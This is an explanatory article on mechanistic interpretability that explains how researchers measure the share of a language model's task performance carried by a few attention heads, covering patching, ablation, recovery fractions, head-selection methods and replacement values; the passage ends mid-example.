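# How much of a language model's task performance a few attention heads account for, and how to measure it

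## What it means for a few attention heads to account for a task

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which parts of such a network produce a given behaviour, and how. Many of its results concern attention heads, which are small components of the network. A mid-sized model has about a thousand of them. Researchers pick a small group of heads, change their outputs while the model runs, and report that the group accounts for some percentage of the model's performance on a task such as naming capital cities. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simple tasks this way in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* and found shares from about 10% to about 90%.

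The percentage of task performance that a few heads account for is a ratio between scores from several runs of the model. It depends on the heads, but also on the prompts, what the researcher substitutes for the heads' normal output, and which scores count as 0% and 100%.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a number of attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network of the ordinary kind). Every head and every MLP block computes a new vector from the current state and adds it to that state. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical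 Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the state at the last token after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP block and a(ℓ,j) the output of head j, out of J heads in the layer.

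An MLP block works on each token position separately, while an attention head moves information between positions. At each position, the head computes a weight for every token up to and including that one, forms a weighted mix of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the residual stream. In the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", what the model computes at "capital" and "Japan" can affect the word it predicts next only if some attention head carries that information to the position of "is". This is why Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads.

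After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) shows that because the final vector is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from each component (leaving aside a normalising step). An experimenter can therefore replace one head's output with another vector without changing the other terms in that layer's attention sum. But later components take the altered total as their input, so the measured effect of the replacement includes any changes it causes in them.

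According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Researchers identify each head by layer and index. For example, the output of head (L16, H25) decodes to words like "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital.

### What counts as a task

A task here is a set of prompts, each with a right answer. Yang and colleagues pose the capital-city task by instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") and by example ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They also use the prompt "Japan:", which names the country but doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a capital, a currency or a language. The right answer is still "Tokyo", but the model usually continues with something else.

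The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of prompts the model answers correctly. Accuracy varies widely with the wording of the prompts, so "performance on the task" always means performance on a particular set of prompts. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of a fixed list of words, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between wordings.

A finer measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends at "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, had a mean logit difference of 3.56. In a single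 sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, because many continuations other than the two names are possible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures. If a component makes every name more likely, it raises both logits and its effect cancels out. The logit difference also captures effects too small to change the model's top answer.

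### Patching and ablation on one prompt

The simplest evidence that certain heads matter for a task is a correlation between their activity and the model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues studied lexical task heads, whose decoded outputs name the task, such as (L16, H25). More of these heads were active, and their outputs were larger, on prompts the model answered correctly than on prompts it got wrong. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose along with the number or strength of active heads as the prompt included more examples.

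We would expect that pattern if the heads carry the task information, but also if a clear prompt activates many parts of the model at once and some other part performs the task. An intervention can distinguish these possibilities because the experimenter runs the same model on the same prompt twice, changing only the heads' outputs between runs. If the answer changes, the change in those outputs caused it.

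Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. It replaces a component's output during one run with a value recorded in other runs. For the prompt "Japan:" it goes like this:

1. Run the model on many capital-city prompts about various countries, such as "The capital city of Peru is".
2. At the last token of each prompt, record the output of every head in the head set, the small group under test.
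3. Average the recorded outputs over the prompts, separately for each head.
4. Run the model on "Japan:". When the computation reaches a head in the set, discard its output and write the average in its place. Let all later components compute as usual.
5. Check whether the model now outputs "Tokyo".
6. Repeat with other bare country names and compare the accuracy with that of the same prompts unpatched.

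The value for head c on task t is Ā(c,t) = (1/N) Σ A(c,p), where p runs over the N prompts of the task and A(c,p) is the head's output on prompt p. A head's output on one prompt might contain the answer to that prompt, such as Lima or Paris. Averaging over many countries averages out the individual answers and keeps what the prompts share, which is the request for a capital. Yang and colleagues also multiplied the average by a scaling factor, which let them control the signal's strength as well as its content. Todd and colleagues had earlier averaged over example-based prompts, and Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

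Patching can only reveal components that deal with the difference between the source prompts and the destination prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language. In the capital-city experiment, the difference is the task information, so a head that responds the same way to "Japan:" and to the full question will appear to do nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily.

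Ablation replaces a component's output with a value meant to remove the information it carries. The experimenter starts from a prompt the model completes correctly, such as "The capital city of Japan is", overwrites the outputs of the head set with zeros, with an average, or with their values on another prompt, and checks whether the model still answers "Tokyo". The choice among these values affects the result. Ablation and patching both overwrite activations, but papers differ on how the two terms relate. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) count patching as one type of ablation in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, while Heimersheim and Nanda introduce ablation as zeroing out activations and contrast patching with it.

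### Restoring, removing and isolating

A researcher can use these tools to test a head set in three ways. The researcher chooses the set from a candidate pool, which contains every component eligible for selection, for example every attention head but no MLP block.

| Design | Starting point | Intervention | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | A run without the task information ("Japan:") | Put in the head set's informative outputs | How much performance returns? |
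| Removing | A run that works | Ablate the head set | How much performance disappears? |
| Isolating | A run that works | Ablate everything in the candidate pool except the head set | How much performance remains? |

Of seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared, three restored and four isolated, and no two used the same method in every respect.

Restoring a head and removing it can give opposite results about its importance. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two imaginary circuits. In the first, the model needs two heads, A and B, to answer correctly. Restoring A alone doesn't improve performance, because B still lacks its information, but removing A alone destroys performance. In the second, either head is enough, so restoring A alone recovers full performance, and removing A alone has no effect because B is still there. A real model can contain both arrangements, including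 backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heads can therefore contribute to a task even when removing them barely lowers performance, and restoring them can recover most of the performance even when the model doesn't need them.

Restoring performance also depends on the rest of the model, which patching leaves intact. According to Yang and colleagues, lexical task heads signal that the prompt calls for a city, and other heads, called retrieval heads, then extract the right attribute of Japan, "Tokyo". If patching the lexical task heads restores half of the performance, that half also depends on the retrieval heads and MLP blocks downstream.

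Isolating the heads is more demanding, though how much more depends on which other components are candidates for ablation. Wang and colleagues explained the Mary-and-John task with 26 of GPT-2 small's heads and tested the explanation by ablating the other heads while leaving the MLP blocks intact. When they did knock out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their test can therefore establish that the 26 heads suffice when the MLP blocks are intact, but not that they suffice on their own.

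The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" obscure some of this. Heimersheim and Nanda call activations sufficient if restoring them brings the behaviour back. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call a set of components sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone, which can be tested by isolating the set. A set of heads can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore looks for a pattern across interventions: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

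### The recovery fraction

To turn the outcome of an intervention into a percentage, researchers need to fix two reference points. The floor, B, is the performance that counts as 0%, and the ceiling, C, the performance that counts as 100%. If I is the performance under the intervention, the recovery fraction is

R = (I − B) / (C − B)

Suppose the model names the right capital on 20% of bare prompts and 80% of prompts with full instructions, and that patching the head set into the bare prompts raises accuracy to 50%. Patching recovers 30 of the 60 points between floor and ceiling, so R = 50%. If the floor had been 40%, the same patched accuracy would give R = 25%.

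*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) applies the same formula to logit differences, taking the floor from a run on a corrupted prompt and the ceiling from a run on the clean one. R usually falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't have to. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so an intervention that leaves them out can give an R above 1.

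In an experiment that removes heads, R is the share of performance that remains, and 1 − R is the share lost. In one that isolates heads, R is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues divide by the full model's logit difference without subtracting a floor, which is equivalent to setting B to zero.

Todd and colleagues took ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and summed the heads' average outputs into one vector per task. Adding that vector to the residual stream while the model processed prompts without examples raised mean accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. They had kept only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so the ceiling is 100% by construction, and R is 52/94.5, or about 55%. Todd and colleagues instead read the accuracy directly, 57.5%, as the proportion of task performance that the vector encodes. The two figures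 are close because the floor is low.

R describes what happens under one intervention on one set of heads, so the shares for different sets need not add up to 100%. If either of two heads is enough for the task, restoring each one separately gives 100%, and the shares add up to 200%. An R of 55% therefore doesn't mean that these heads contribute 55% of the performance and other components contribute the remaining 45%.

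An explanation can be correct and still cover very little of a model's performance, so we compute the recovery fraction to measure how much it covers. Heads that signal "city" and heads that then extract "Tokyo" might account for most of what the model does with capital-city prompts or only a small part of it, and examples of heads with suggestive outputs cannot settle which. The fraction should be read against the size of the set. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude from the spread in their results that lexical task heads are a partial mechanism whose importance varies from task to task. On a task where recovery is near 10%, the low end of their range, most of the gap between the bare prompt and the full one remains unexplained.

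## Choosing the heads to test

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which can form about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten. That is too many to test, so researchers score each head and keep those that rank highest or pass a threshold. They can get the score by patching each head in turn, by decoding the head's output into words, by estimating the effect of patching from a gradient, or by fitting an adjustable gate to every head at once. These methods often select different heads for the same task.

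### Patching one head at a time

The most direct way to score a head is to patch it alone and measure the effect. Todd and colleagues used this score to find function vector heads. These are the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer when their average output on informative prompts is patched into uninformative ones. For each task, the informative prompts give worked examples and then a query, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Todd and colleagues kept only those for which the model ranks the right answer first. The uninformative prompts have the same format, but with the examples' answers shuffled, as in "England: Seoul; Korea: London; Japan:".

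For each head c, they patch its average output on the informative prompts of task t, Ā(c,t), into a run on a shuffled prompt q, and measure how much the probability of the right answer y rises:

CIE(c,q) = P(y | q, with c set to Ā(c,t)) − P(y | q)

This is the causal indirect effect. Averaging it over prompts and tasks gives the average indirect effect:

AIE(c) = (1/|T|) Σ(t in T) (1/|Q(t)|) Σ(q in Q(t)) CIE(c,q)

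where T is the set of tasks and Q(t) the set of shuffled prompts for task t. The outcome is a ranking of all the heads, and the ten GPT-J heads described earlier are its top ten. Because the average runs over tasks, Todd and colleagues use the same head set for every task. A head that matters a great deal for antonyms and nothing else will rank low.

Using shuffled prompts also affects which heads can score well. A shuffled capital-city prompt still contains a list of cities, which helps the model answer. Over six tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of shuffled prompts correctly, compared with 5.5% of prompts without examples. A head that only signals that the answer is a city may therefore add little to a shuffled prompt, even if it would add a lot to the bare prompt "Japan:".

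The procedure takes a lot of compute because every head requires a separate run on every prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the same score on 12 models. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B on 26 tasks with 100 prompts each takes about 2.7 million runs. Patching heads one at a time can also miss heads that work only in combination, like A and B in the imaginary circuit above.

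### Decoding a head's output

Yang and colleagues select lexical task heads by examining the heads' outputs, without intervening on the model. They convert a head's output at the last token into a score for every vocabulary token, using the step the model normally applies to its final vector. This technique is called the logit lens. They then compare the ten highest-scoring tokens with a list, written in advance, of words that describe the task. The list for capital cities consists of variants of "city" and "capital", and the one for antonyms includes "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse".

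A head passes on a prompt if at least one of its top 10 tokens matches the list (n = 1, k = 10). It counts as a lexical task head for a prompting style if it passes on at least 10% of the prompts in that style (p = 10%). Each task therefore has a separate set of heads for each style, though on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads are shared between instructions and examples.

These thresholds are lenient. On the prompt "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's", the top tokens of head (L14, H13) include "Quiz", "company", "itors" and "URI", and the single match, "company", is enough for the prompt to count. A head could fail on nine prompts out of ten and still qualify. "Company" is also in the prompt, so a head that only copies words from the instruction could pass. The 73% overlap between prompt styles suggests copying isn't the usual explanation, since example-based prompts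 don't name the task.

Yang and colleagues varied all three thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B. In each task, the number of qualifying heads fell as they raised n or p and grew as they raised k. They describe the chosen values as heuristic and the word lists as subjective. To check the lists, they had three other language models write new ones and found comparable heads with them. That makes it less likely that the result depends on one group's vocabulary, but any word list will miss heads that represent a task in a form that doesn't decode into words.

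One advantage of this criterion is that it doesn't depend on the effect of patching. Accuracy rises when Yang and colleagues later patch the selected heads, but they didn't choose the heads for that effect.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching takes more compute as the number of things to patch grows. Many researchers want to score the connections between components as well as the components themselves. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 such connections, or edges, each carrying the output of one component into the input of a later one. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

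The experimenter needs a clean prompt s, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted prompt s′ that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They also need a loss L, which is low when the model's answer fits the clean prompt. A backward pass computes the gradient of the loss: for each number inside the model, how quickly the loss changes when that number changes slightly. The estimate for the edge from component u to component v is

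score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥL(s)

where z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL(s) is the gradient with respect to the input of v. In words, it multiplies the change that patching would make by the loss's sensitivity to small changes. One backward pass supplies the sensitivities for all edges, so there is no need for a run per edge.

The estimate fails where the loss is flat near the clean activation but changes further along. The gradient is then close to zero, and an important edge gets a score close to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input tokens matter to a model. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points on the straight line between the two prompts:

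score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σ(k=1 to m) ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))

Here e and e′ are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, regardless of the number of edges. Li and Subramani apply the same idea to whole components. They take the gradient with respect to each component's output, which gives one score for each attention head and MLP block.

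The researcher uses the scores to build a circuit, the subset of components and edges that is supposed to explain the behaviour. They can take the n edges with the largest absolute scores, or start at the model's output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the part already chosen. Using absolute scores keeps components that make the right answer less likely.

Gradient-based scores only approximate patching scores. On the Mary-and-John task, with logit difference as the measure, circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from real patching scores soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. A gradient method can shorten the list of candidates, but finding out what the chosen set does still requires intervening on it.

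Earlier studies often judged such methods by how much their circuits overlapped with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can overlap heavily with a hand-built one and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On a second task, in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the equivalent circuit reached only 51%. Overlap counts every component equally, but a circuit can fail because a single connection is missing. In sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits were useless until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input tokens to the first MLP block.

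### Fitting a gate to every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) score all the heads together in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and leave the model's own weights fixed. They adjust the gates by gradient descent to maximize the probability the model gives to the correct text. The method needs only prompts with correct continuations, not corrupted prompts or word lists, so it also works for long answers such as worked solutions in mathematics.

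A gate that ends near 1 is ambiguous. The head may help with the task, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushes its gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (giving G⁺) and once with a slight pressure towards 0 (giving G⁻). A head's role follows from how its gate responds:

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Predicted effect of ablation |
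|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |

To check these predictions, the researchers fitted gates for mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions in four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. Starting from the G⁺ gates, they went down the list of heads for each role, setting gates to 0 and to 1 and comparing the log-probability of the correct text. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left. These results support the labels inside the gated model, where other heads are already scaled down, but a head could have a different role in the unmodified model.

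The labels also vary from one fit to the next. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. For syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in at least one fit, but only 1.4% did in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that suffice for a task, and that each fit finds one of them. Fitting the gates jointly lets the scores reflect interactions between heads, but it also makes a head's score depend on which others the fit has kept.

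Facilitating heads can do different jobs. If the prompts teach the antonym task by example, the set will include heads that identify the task as well as heads that help produce the antonym. A variant of the method narrows the set by fitting gates that preserve performance on prompts that give instructions while destroying it on prompts that give examples, or the reverse.

### How far the methods agree

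Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the two sets largely disjoint, although both kinds are supposed to convey which task the model should perform. One possible reason is that the function vector ranking averages over tasks, while the lexical criterion applies to each task separately. Another is that a head's output can name the task in words without raising the probability of the answer on a shuffled prompt, particularly if the shuffled examples already show that the answer is a city.

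Two scores can select entirely different heads even when their rankings are related. Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In seven of their 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap. But in most models, the function vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. So when they test either type of head, they also run a version that excludes the top heads of the other type.

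Function vector heads and causal head gating agree better. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Nam and colleagues selected the heads whose average indirect effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. They took each head's highest facilitation score over ten fits per task, and the selected heads scored significantly higher than the rest. They expect gating to flag many more heads than patching, because patching responds only to the particular contrast between two sets of prompts.

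Even two gradient methods can select different components for the same task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which uses the same kind of product but changes the rules for the backward pass. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean index of 0.23, which for two sets of 20 would mean about seven or eight shared components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, which would mean about 14 shared components, so the choice of method changed the set more than the choice of task did.

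These numbers depend partly on which components the method can choose from. Li and Subramani included MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in their two Gemma 2 models. The agreement figure of 0.23 therefore applies to sets that mix MLP blocks with attention heads, and agreement among heads alone could be higher or lower. Because MLP blocks can fill most of a circuit, a researcher who wants to study heads has to restrict the pool to heads, or the method may return hardly any.

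A single method can also select different sets of heads when the prompts change. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a component's importance in GPT-2 small varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it by exact intervention. Researchers then average the scores over a limited number of prompts and apply a cut-off, so a small fluctuation in a score can decide whether a component is included. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching each template separately. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result for function vectors from Davidson and colleagues, who found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads.

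A model may contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, so disagreement between selection criteria doesn't prove that any of these sets is wrong. But it does mean that a low recovery fraction applies only to the heads tested. If patching the lexical task heads recovers 10% of performance on some task, another set of the same size might recover much more.

### Separate prompts for selection and measurement

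A researcher who scores heads and measures recovery on the same prompts will tend to overestimate recovery. Each score combines a real effect with random error, and the top-ranked heads are disproportionately those whose scores were raised by error. Suppose that none of 1,000 heads has any effect, and that each measured effect contains normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The ten highest-scoring heads will average about 2.7 points on the prompts used to choose them and about zero on new prompts.

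It is better to choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure task performance on another. Li and Subramani extract each circuit from 1,000 prompts and measure accuracy on 200 others from the same task, which shows whether the heads matter for that task beyond the prompts used to find them. Yin and Steinhardt separate whole tasks "to avoid leakage", scoring heads on 26 tasks and evaluating them on 19 others, eight of which were not in the original collection. Testing on new tasks can support the broader claim that the heads matter for learning from examples in general.

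How much the new prompts need to differ from those used to choose the heads depends on the claim. If every prompt has the form "The capital city of … is", holding out some countries guards against choosing heads that scored well by chance, but it doesn't test other wordings. Different templates can activate different circuits, so a claim about "the capital-city task" also requires held-out wordings.

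The rule matters most for procedures that rank heads by their effect on the answer, and for gates, which the researcher fits to performance directly. It matters less for lexical task heads, because they are found by decoding, which doesn't use the results of patching. But any setting tuned for accuracy raises the same problem. A researcher who tries several scaling factors for the patched outputs and reports the best one should choose it on separate prompts as well.

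### Fixing or sweeping the number of heads

After ranking the heads, a researcher still has to choose how many to test. Larger sets usually recover more of the task performance, though adding heads that interfere can lower the figure. Choosing the number before seeing the results prevents the researcher from picking one that gives a flattering figure. Todd and colleagues scaled the number roughly with model size, using 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and 100 for Llama 2 70B, or about 2% to 3% of each model's heads. Yin and Steinhardt likewise define function vector heads as the top 2%.

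The alternative is to test a range of sizes and report the result at each. Yin and Steinhardt ablate between 1% and 20% of heads, and Li and Subramani build circuits from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of components. Unlike a test at a single size, this shows whether performance depends on the first few heads or changes steadily as the set grows.

Hanna and colleagues also use a sweep to choose which circuits to compare between tasks. They take the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Since they set that threshold themselves, the result is the size of the circuit.

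Thresholds determine the number of heads only indirectly. The lexical criterion uses the same n, k and p for every task, but the number of heads that pass can differ. Some of the spread between 10% and 90% in Yang and colleagues' results could therefore come from patching more heads on some tasks than on others.

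## Choosing the intervention

The same heads can yield very different recovery fractions depending on how a researcher intervenes on them. Miller and colleagues break the intervention down into six choices. The table lists these choices, along with what Yang and colleagues chose when they patched lexical task heads into bare prompts such as "Japan:".

| Choice | Options | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
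| Granularity | Layers, heads, the separate inputs of a head, neurons | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, another prompt's value | Average over informative prompts, times a factor |
| Token positions | All positions or particular ones | The last token |
| Direction | Take information out of a working run, or put it into a run that lacks it | Put it in |
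| Set | The head set, or everything else in the candidate pool | The head set |

Granularity is the size of the units a researcher intervenes on. A unit can be a whole layer or part of a single head. Within a head, a researcher can intervene separately on the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and on the values, which determine what it copies from there.

How far a replacement spreads depends on whether it targets a node, an edge or a path. A node is a component's whole output, so overwriting it changes the input of every later component. Overwriting an edge changes the input of only one later component. A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output. Path interventions are the most specific, but they are often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

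A head produces an output at every token but may contribute to the task at only one, so token positions matter. Counting heads separately at each position also makes a set of heads look smaller. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

### Four combinations of direction and set

Direction and set each have two options, so there are four possible experiments. In the table, a clean prompt contains the task information and a corrupted prompt lacks it. The last column gives the expected result if the head set is responsible for the task.

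| Design | Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | Clean | The head set, with uninformative values | Performance collapses |
| Restoring | Corrupted | The head set, with clean values | Performance returns |
| Isolating | Clean | The rest of the pool, with uninformative values | Performance stays high |
| Restoring the rest | Corrupted | The rest of the pool, with clean values | Performance stays low |

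The last design has an advantage over removing heads because the researcher fixes the outputs of all the other components in the pool, so backup heads cannot change their outputs to make up for the missing ones.

The target for both restoring and isolating is full performance, but restoring is an easier test to pass because the restored information can still reach the output through components outside the set.

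Restoring a head's output also measures the effect of work done earlier in the model. Suppose a late head copies the name "Mary" to the last position, after other heads have determined which name to copy. The late head's recorded output already includes the result of that work, so patching it in can bring back the right answer. If the researcher isolates the same head, it has to compute its output without the others and may copy the wrong name. A few late heads could therefore restore most of the performance when patched in but preserve almost none of it in isolation.

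### What each replacement value deletes

Replacing a component's output can lower performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing inserts false information. If we overwrite a head's output on "The capital city of Japan is" with its output on "The currency of Peru is", we delete the signal for a city, but we may also insert a signal for a currency. Performance could then fall because of the false signal, even if the model didn't need the original one. To measure a head's importance, we want the effect of deletion alone.

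**Zero ablation** replaces a head's output with zeros, which removes everything the head adds to the residual stream, including any part that is the same on every prompt. If that constant part is large, later components may depend on it, and removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

Researchers usually add **noise**, in the form of random numbers, to the vectors of some input tokens and let the corruption spread through the model. This leaves part of the original information in place. Li and Janson tested how much that matters on GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model gave the right answer a mean probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing those tokens' vectors with a fitted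 constant lowered it to 8.7%. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. At the last token, the best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability after the constant replacement, but no group recovered more than 20.2% after noise.

Replacing a head's output with its average over a set of prompts removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. An average over capital-city prompts keeps the signal for a city. Yang and colleagues patch in this same average to restore the task, so using it to ablate lexical task heads would leave the task information in place. An average over general text would remove most of that information, since few passages call for a capital.

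Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took the second approach and averaged over their models' training data. One objection from Chan and colleagues (2022), who proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, is that the average may be a value the component never produces, with unpredictable effects on the model. Gao and colleagues answer that unnatural values should harm performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That defence works when isolating a circuit, because the harm lowers the circuit's score. In a removal experiment, however, the same harm would make the ablated heads look more important than they are.

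Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt, so the replacement is always a value the head produces. This removes whatever differs between the two prompts and keeps what they share. Many researchers pair each prompt with a close variant, which keeps almost everything except the detail under study. This reduces spoofing but can also hide parts of the mechanism. In one of Gao and colleagues' Python experiments, the task is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so resampling misses the components that copy the name to the final token. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with resampling from paired prompts than with averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

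Resampling can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested this in the open model Pythia 2.8B, on a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Overwriting the whole model with averages gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing among the three sports. Overwriting it with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because those values carry the other athlete's sport. The floor in the recovery fraction therefore depends on the replacement value too.

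**An optimised constant.** Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when the component's value is a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The expectation E runs over the task's prompts. They find a* by starting from the average and improving it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also starts from the average. It allows up to 1,000 training steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves.

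No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of the constants' expected losses, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since all these replacements delete all the information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of a* to spoofing.

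By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage in ordinary ablation. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the loss under the optimised constant was 33.0% of the loss under the average, 17.7% of that under resampling from random task prompts, and 11.1% of that under zero. The methods also ranked the components differently. The ranking from the optimised constant had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from paired prompts, compared with 0.590 for the ranking from zero ablation.

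An optimised constant can understate how much a head contributes to task information, because it is fitted to preserve performance and can keep any useful information that the task's prompts share. For a lexical task head on capital-city prompts, the best constant may well be one that signals a city. Ablating the head would then barely reduce performance, even if the model relied on that signal for every answer. The method suits questions about information that varies within a task, such as which name or country is in the prompt.

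### A model with a known algorithm

The replacement value can also determine which components count as part of the mechanism. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer. The tool Tracr compiled its weights from a short program instead of training them, so the algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

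The model has two layers with one head each, and it uses only the second layer's head. One edge runs from the input directly to that head. The only information the model uses from this edge is the position of each token. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Zero ablation destroys the positional information, and the model fails without it. The edge belongs to the circuit.
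- Resampling replaces the input with another string's. The first token is still first and the second still second, so the positional information is unchanged and the model works as before. The edge doesn't belong to the circuit.

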